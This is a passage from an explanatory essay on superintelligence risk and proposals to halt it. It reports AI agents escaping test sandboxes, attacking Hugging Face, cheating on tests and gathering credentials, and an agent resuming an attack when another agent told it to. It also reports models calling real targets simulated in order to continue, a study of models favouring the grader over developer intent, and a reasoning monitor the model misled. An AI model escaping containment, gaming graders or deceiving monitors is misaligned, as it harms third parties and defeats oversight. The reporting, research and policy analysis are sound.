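Without a proof, people have to rely on probabilities. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt finds this unacceptable, arguing in the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its controls, however small. Jan Leike, who then led alignment at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution is either good enough or not. Yampolskiy agreed with Hunt that any solution would be probabilistic, but thought that research might raise the chance of success from 1 per cent to perhaps 2. Whether an imperfect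 solution can be good enough depends largely on whether people can correct its remaining failures.

### Grown, with no second try

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle but expects people to fail at it. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they would have to learn those ideas by making mistakes, and he doesn't expect them to survive the mistakes.

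In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the fact that companies grow AI through training instead of designing it. So when a system misbehaves, engineers can't find and fix the faulty part. They can train the system not to behave that way, but this may remove the cause or may only teach the system when to avoid the behavior.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to produce a result does not make it want that result. They mainly compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting sex and sweet food, which used to help them do that, and then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. This would have been hard to predict from watching their ancestors, because the difference between wanting sweetness and needing energy hardly mattered until people could separate the two. A superintelligence would likewise have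 options that its training never covered.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. While AI is too weak to overpower humanity, people can survive its failures and study them. Once it is strong enough, a single failure could kill everyone, so methods developed on weaker systems would have to work on a much stronger one at the first attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones, a mistake that would have been trivial to correct on the ground.

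Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that researchers can learn beforehand even if they have to succeed on the first critical try. They can produce deception and similar problems in weaker systems and practise fixing them there. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the final step may also be small.

This is a good objection to the idea that researchers will be starting from nothing, but one important change is not gradual. An AI has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, but only as long as it would lose a conflict with people. Testers can't give a system a real opportunity to take over to see what it does. They can stage a fake one, but the test is informative only if the system doesn't realise that the opportunity is fake. OpenAI's Astra, as mentioned above, noticed about half the time that it was being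 tested.

### The case for careful practice

Amodei thinks careful work on today's systems could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in slowing AI down in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own, or deceive and cheat to any significant degree. He writes that studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can study real misbehaviour in systems that are not yet strong enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability would make a large difference if developers used the time for alignment.

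Amodei and Yudkowsky agree that developers can learn from mistakes on weaker systems, and that mistakes on stronger ones may be fatal. They disagree about how much those lessons will apply to the stronger systems. Amodei is one of the most hopeful people in the industry, but even he does not think that developers are on course to succeed at their current speed. He believes that AI has improved drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control it.

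### What AI systems did in 2026

The incidents that alarmed Amodei are useful evidence because they happened by accident. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. They broke into parts of the company's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the activity came from a research model the company never meant to release.

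METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It found that about 700 agents, or copies of the AI working without supervision, attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

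The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but thought that the test also checked how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, but gained nothing because their version of the test had no such check. Some collected passwords and access that were of no use for their own task but might help the group, which resembles the instrumental convergence that Bostrom predicted. One agent stopped because it judged the attack unauthorised, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

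OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found the same kind of misbehaviour was more than 100 times rarer with its usual product set-up. A monitoring system that reads the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

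The incident shows that present systems can do real damage in pursuit of a trivial goal and that existing safeguards can prevent much of it, but it can't show that those safeguards would contain a superintelligence. A hundredfold reduction in the failure rate is also less reassuring when a system runs very often and a single failure could be fatal. If the rate fell from one in 1,000 runs to one in 100,000, a million runs would still produce about ten failures.

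In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude online. Anthropic first found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and then found the fourth. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

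The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. After a closer look, the company concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. To test this, researchers restarted the model from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence it saw. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might be doing harm, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

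Another model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. But it usually continued the attack when the researchers restarted it, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

The fall from 80 to 30 per cent is evidence that alignment work helps, though Anthropic warns that the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated before doing anything harmful, which was true in this experiment. Less encouragingly, Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI's experience suggests that reading an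 AI's reasoning works well, but it works only while the reasoning reliably reflects what the AI is doing.

The evidence from the four models shows that an AI can have the information it needs to recognise that it is doing harm and still carry on. This seems to weaken Ernest Davis's argument that a machine clever enough to understand human morals should be easy to make obey them. The evidence does not show that current AI secretly wants power, since Anthropic reports that none of the models tried to hide its actions, coordinate with others or pursue anything beyond its task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

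### Learning to please the grader

In both companies' incidents, AI systems tried to succeed at a test at the expense of what their developers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether training can produce this tendency. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores an AI's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both produce the same behaviour, so training cannot select for the first.

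To separate them, the researchers took an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then did a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used training because a model might have disbelieved the same claims in its instructions or recognised them as a test.

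| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing, leaders prefer honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders prefer finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would have done the opposite and broken its promise more often in the second case. The tendency to side with the grader also rose, on average, across 14 programming tests. The researchers also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that others had trained to cheat. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

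This is fairly direct support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training a system to produce a result doesn't make it want that result. But these versions of o3 had received no safety training, OpenAI did not release them, and the strength of the trend varied from one test to another. The experiment also doesn't show what such a model would do when no one is grading it, or whether a superintelligence would learn the same thing. A model that wants approval might be quite manageable while people control the grader, but as Højmark and colleagues point out, a more capable one might try to take over the grading. They also did the kind of work Amodei hopes for, finding a way to measure a problem that ordinary testing would miss.

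### How much time is left?

Researchers may know how to make progress on alignment and still run out of time. METR spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic is improving its AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, though its researchers were not confident of this and had changed their minds several times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

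According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, recursive self-improvement has begun, although people still direct the work. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's warning line of two years' worth of progress in one year.

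METR also measures the "time horizon" of public models, using a method that its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and has AI attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks.

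The energy entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam relies partly on data from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026, agents there could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to the 50 per cent success rate that METR uses, but for tasks about a ninth as long. Naam says that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. But the agents' success rate had doubled from 23 per cent in March, so this evidence casts more doubt on the shortest forecasts than on rapid progress.

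For alignment, it matters most which kinds of research AI speeds up. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research involves a lot of work like this, including deciding what to test and whether a reassuring result is meaningful.

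AI could therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Suppose that at the old pace, superintelligence would take ten years and solving alignment would take eight. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research but makes alignment research only 1.3 times as fast, superintelligence arrives after five years and alignment is solved after a little more than six. OpenAI has moved more people to the problem, and its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September. Extra staff can make up for some of the difference, but not all of it if AI keeps speeding up capabilities research more.

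### What the experts expect

Experts disagree widely about the outcome. In 2023 Christiano, who had answered Yudkowsky's pessimism the year before, put the chance that people would build AI systems that take over at 22 per cent. In November 2026 he publicly warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He also said there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

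Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that a naive reading of some evidence implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones calls a forecast of an overthrow within six months an outlier, and reports that even most people who worry about such risks think they are a few years away. It adds that the circle is small (Cotra and Christiano are married), so its members' agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

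In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will lose control that year. He says he has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to turn out well.

AI researchers in general have been less worried, at least until recently. In late 2023, Katja Grace's group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. It asked some how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so these numbers are rough impressions at best. The survey also predates the evidence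 from 2026.

No one has a track record of predicting takeovers, so precise percentages should not carry much weight. But Christiano's change of view is notable because he had long been among the best-informed critics of the most pessimistic arguments. He now wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

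## Can AGI development be halted?

Yudkowsky and others founded MIRI to build superintelligence, but the institute now wants governments to ban anyone from building it. The change followed years of disappointing research. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its main research programme had made too little progress and that it was looking for other approaches.

In an open letter in March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought they were asking for far too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In January 2024, MIRI prioritised policy and public communication over research,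 saying that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt.

### The book and the draft treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI methods. In the book's online supplement, they add that chips should have kill switches, much as nuclear reactors have emergency shutdowns. They admit that switches would not be enough, since there may be no warning before a disaster.

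Members of Congress asked MIRI what legislation would help. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was a first answer, from people who describe themselves as "not policy experts". MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and set two limits:

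- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.

Anyone may train a model below the lower limit. The upper limit is strict by present standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the upper limit allows. Nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using the existing one.

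The draft also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that most leading developers were using in 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, 16 would take five years to reach the upper limit.

Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. This ban is the closest part of the draft to Joy's relinquishment, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services, and inspectors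 would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that other powerful states could join. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by "other means", which the report leaves vague.

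Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. They suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that their methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it takes further argument to show that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt it now. The book gives far less space to those two claims. Scher and colleagues do offer reasons to act soon. Nobody can reliably predict at what point an AI will become dangerous, so a delayed halt may come too late. Chips are also spreading. And once an AI can do much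 of the work of AI research, banning new training runs is no longer enough, because governments must also control how people use existing models.

That last condition is already partly met, since Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a response that would be much more intrusive than counting chips. Inspectors would audit the jobs using the most computing power to check whether they are research into more capable AI, limit how long AI agents may work unsupervised, and bar agents from starting training runs.

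### What other proposals would forbid

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which preceded MIRI's draft, drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Proposals have since multiplied, and they differ on what to forbid and for how long.

The shortest proposal for a halt is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Because of the second condition,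 the ban would stay if most people did not want a superintelligence, even after researchers had shown how to control one.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the same institute, gives the longest argument for a ban. It describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre would let developers build systems with one or two of these, which he calls "Tool AI", but ban systems with all three. He proposes caps on computing power, strict legal liability for developers who approach the combination, and heavier rules for riskier systems. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because a few companies would hold enormous power and people would have handed their future to another species. In his view, humanity might still choose to build such systems one day, but only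 deliberately and as a whole. A transhumanist could accept that as a delay, though the title suggests that Aguirre does not share the transhumanist goal.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, drafted a bill based on this idea, the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities. Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so in practice much would depend on the bill's power to monitor and restrict "precursors" that could contribute to such a system.

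ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with members of the American Congress from both parties. Its founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would prohibit superintelligence but leave other AI development alone. He argues that merely slowing progress toward superintelligence would not reduce the risk of extinction. That claim is too strong if the extra time lets researchers make progress on alignment, but if they make none, the risk will be the same when superintelligence arrives.

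US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and presented it on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, a penalty that Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* calls the "corporate death penalty".

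Whether the American bill would permanently ban AGI depends on how it defines the AI it covers. The sponsors' announcement describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill's summary also includes AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, the permanent ban would cover AGI, and lawyers might well argue over whether it covers some systems already on sale.

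In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan for a "hardwired" pause. The plan is to stop training new frontier models for about ten years by changing which chips the world makes.

| Proposal | What it forbids | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | A long record of success in alignment, expert agreement and strong controls |
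| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| *Keep the Future Human* | AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the top human level | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern it, and a decision by humanity as a whole |
| UK bill | AI able to defeat the British authorities | Open-ended |
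| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development for now | The pause ends when a new department has rules in place; the ban does not end |
| Hardwired pause | Training new frontier models | The end of about ten years |

All these proposals would let people keep at least some of today's AI. The two bills would also commit their governments to seeking an international agreement, because a national law does not stop other countries from building what it bans.

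### How chips could enforce a halt

To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, works backwards to find how each of the network's numbers should change, and then changes them. For the largest models, developers must split this work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the hardwired pause, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The chips fill a site in Texas larger than Central Park.

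Very few companies can make such chips.

- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory.
- Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need.

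A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by some of the authors of the hardwired pause, explains how they would use this:

1. Governments register the chips that already exist and check that nobody is training new frontier models on them.
2. Factories stop making chips that can train such models. They make inference-only chips instead, which can run a finished model but are no practical use for training one. Running a model requires only the first of the three steps of training, so designers can restrict the operations needed for the others.
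3. Designers can also make the new chips run only approved models. In the strictest version, an approved model's numbers are part of the circuit, so nobody can change them.
4. As the new chips spread, governments retire the old ones.

Chips with a model built in already exist. They sell poorly because a better model soon makes them obsolete, and a pause would remove that drawback. People could keep using AI and companies could keep earning money from it, so it is easier to win support for this plan than for one that switches data centres off. The plan also allows some training-capable chips to remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

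Changing the chips would help with a weakness that Scher and colleagues see in their proposed agreement. Their monitored data centres would still contain chips that can train AI, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, adds that a rogue developer needs less time as the best permitted AI improves, because that AI helps with the remaining research. If the data centres held only inference chips, the country would first have to rebuild its hardware. Scher and colleagues think this could take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. The hardwired pause keeps much of that industry running, so rebuilding would probably take less time.

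The hardwired pause would not stop all progress. AI agents on inference-only chips could still help people invent more efficient training methods, even if nobody could yet use those methods at scale. For this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting both the use of existing AI and progress in algorithms among the powers that authorities may need.

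### What could inspectors find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals and divides inspectors' work into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

They consider the first task achievable. Inspectors could live on site, use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. The second task is also manageable while so few factories make the chips. A new factory for frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complex to hide.

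Hidden chips are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Its survey looked only for large sites, and governments could learn far more from sales records, informants and spies. Fithian notes that American businesses have a strong tax incentive to declare expensive equipment. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips could remain unaccounted for.

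Satellites can reliably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100s, mainly because its cooling equipment looks too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 chips) and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice, though they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

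Whether this is good enough depends on the limit that inspectors have to enforce. Aguirre would ban training runs only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Assuming the same speed per chip as before, a hidden site would take this long to reach each of them:

| H100-equivalents in the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
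| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Satellite monitoring could probably enforce Aguirre's limit against everyone except a state with a very well hidden giant computing cluster. It could not enforce MIRI's limit, because a cluster too small to detect by satellite would exceed it within a month. MIRI's agreement therefore depends on informants, interviews and thorough records of who owns the chips. But exceeding MIRI's limit would not give a cheater a superintelligence, or even a model as good as today's best. The limit is low to leave a margin for error, and much of that margin would remain after some cheating. Aguirre's limit is easier to police but leaves less room for a mistake about what is dangerous.

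Fithian similarly argues that a cheat would gain nothing without going beyond Astra, which would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years while their owner pretended to use them for something else. He compares this to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of just the *Mona Lisa*. He admits that the tools for checking what chips are doing still need development.

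### How long would a compute cap hold?

All of these estimates assume that a dangerous AI will keep needing as much computing power as it does today. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and governments cap training at 10²⁴. A developer who respects the cap can build the dangerous model once algorithms are 1,000 times more efficient, which takes about 6.3 years if efficiency triples every year. In general, the cap prevents this for log *R* / log *g* years, where *R* is the computing power a dangerous model needs today divided by the cap, and *g* is the factor by which efficiency multiplies each year.

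| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (a research ban mostly works) | 17 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 times (the historical rate) | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times (AI speeds up the research) | 3 years | 1 year |

The rate of gain matters more than any small adjustment to the cap, and this is the best argument for MIRI's unpopular restrictions on research. Without them, a halt meant to last for decades would fail within ten years. The gains also come unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another idea of that size would shorten the time a cap stays effective, with little warning.

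Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. If training efficiency triples every year, then after four years 10,000 chips could do what 810,000 do today. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. The hardwired pause, according to its proposal, could likewise last a decade or more "depending on" how quickly training becomes more efficient.

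Developers may also stop relying on huge training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that many rules assume progress comes from larger initial training runs, while companies were increasingly getting better results by letting a model reason for longer when it answers. A limit on training does not restrict that. As a partial answer, Aguirre proposes capping both the size of a system's training and the speed at which it runs (at 10²⁰ operations a second).

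*The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to halt AGI development. Some of the changes it describes are reversible, such as AI companies gaining too much influence over policy. Others would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chip production beyond a few factories and the spread of training methods that link many scattered sites. The invention of new kinds of AI that need less computing power would be almost impossible to undo, as would the release of autonomous AI models that anyone can copy.

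### What governments and voters have said

Governments had a chance to respond in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and the heads of several rival companies broadly agreed. On 14 September, the mere prospect of a slowdown sent shares in Nvidia down 3 per cent and shares in Intel down 6 per cent.

President Trump dismissed the warnings. He said that the United States was leading China in AI and that whoever wins in AI wins, according to Ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) quotes him as calling opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* doubts that he knew the word's technical meaning, because in the same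 speech he ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His government is not united, though. By Miotti's account, Vice President Vance told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop.

China's first reactions were also hostile. Ynet reports that *Global Times*, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic meant to hold China back and shut it out of writing the rules. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt international cooperation on AI. These were objections to an American company's plan for democracies to agree on standards and then find ways to make China comply, so we cannot infer from them how China would answer an offer to stop on equal terms.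 According to Stanisland Magazine, President Xi addressed the danger at an AI conference in Shanghai, but expressed confidence that AI would "always remain under human control".

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law. The Sanders–Casar bill was also unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority.

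The public is more sympathetic. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position. Neither result shows how many people would accept the downsides of a halt or change their vote over it. Still, a politician who supported a halt would not be going against public opinion.

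### Would states refuse, or cheat?

Sceptics mostly doubt that China would agree. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* complains that Sanders never explains why China would freeze an industry it considers strategically vital when its models are only months behind American ones. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, accepts that the danger deserves attention but considers a worldwide pause "structurally unlikely" (*Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*). Semafor's *View* says brave leaders are scarcer than chips, commenting on a similar plan for a temporary pause by the United States and China.

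The advocates of a halt agree that one country can't do it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the leading Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause on other countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The hardwired pause is based on the assumption that each government will stop only if it can verify that the other has stopped too. This is the trust dilemma again, and verification helps because it lets a government that wants to keep the agreement prove that it is doing so.

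China has one good reason to consider such an offer. Fithian says that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so it may well lose an open race, while a halt would stop its rival from pulling further ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up the American lead, which might attract China but could put off an American president who believes that whoever wins in AI wins. Both governments would have to come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues think they would if they understood the danger, but this is a hope, since leaders have so far mostly rejected the argument.

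Sceptics also point to US restrictions on chip sales to China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* observes that within a year a Chinese company, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre chips that the controls were meant to block. The institute concludes that capability moved elsewhere rather than disappearing. But those chips were less advanced than TSMC's best, and Fithian says that China still can't build the most advanced chip-printing machines and imports parts even for the second-best kind. The controls slowed China down without stopping it. That would not be enough for a permanent ban, but it might be enough for a ten-year pause. China was also evading limits that a rival had imposed on it alone. It might behave differently under limits that bound both sides, though the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme suggests it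 might not.

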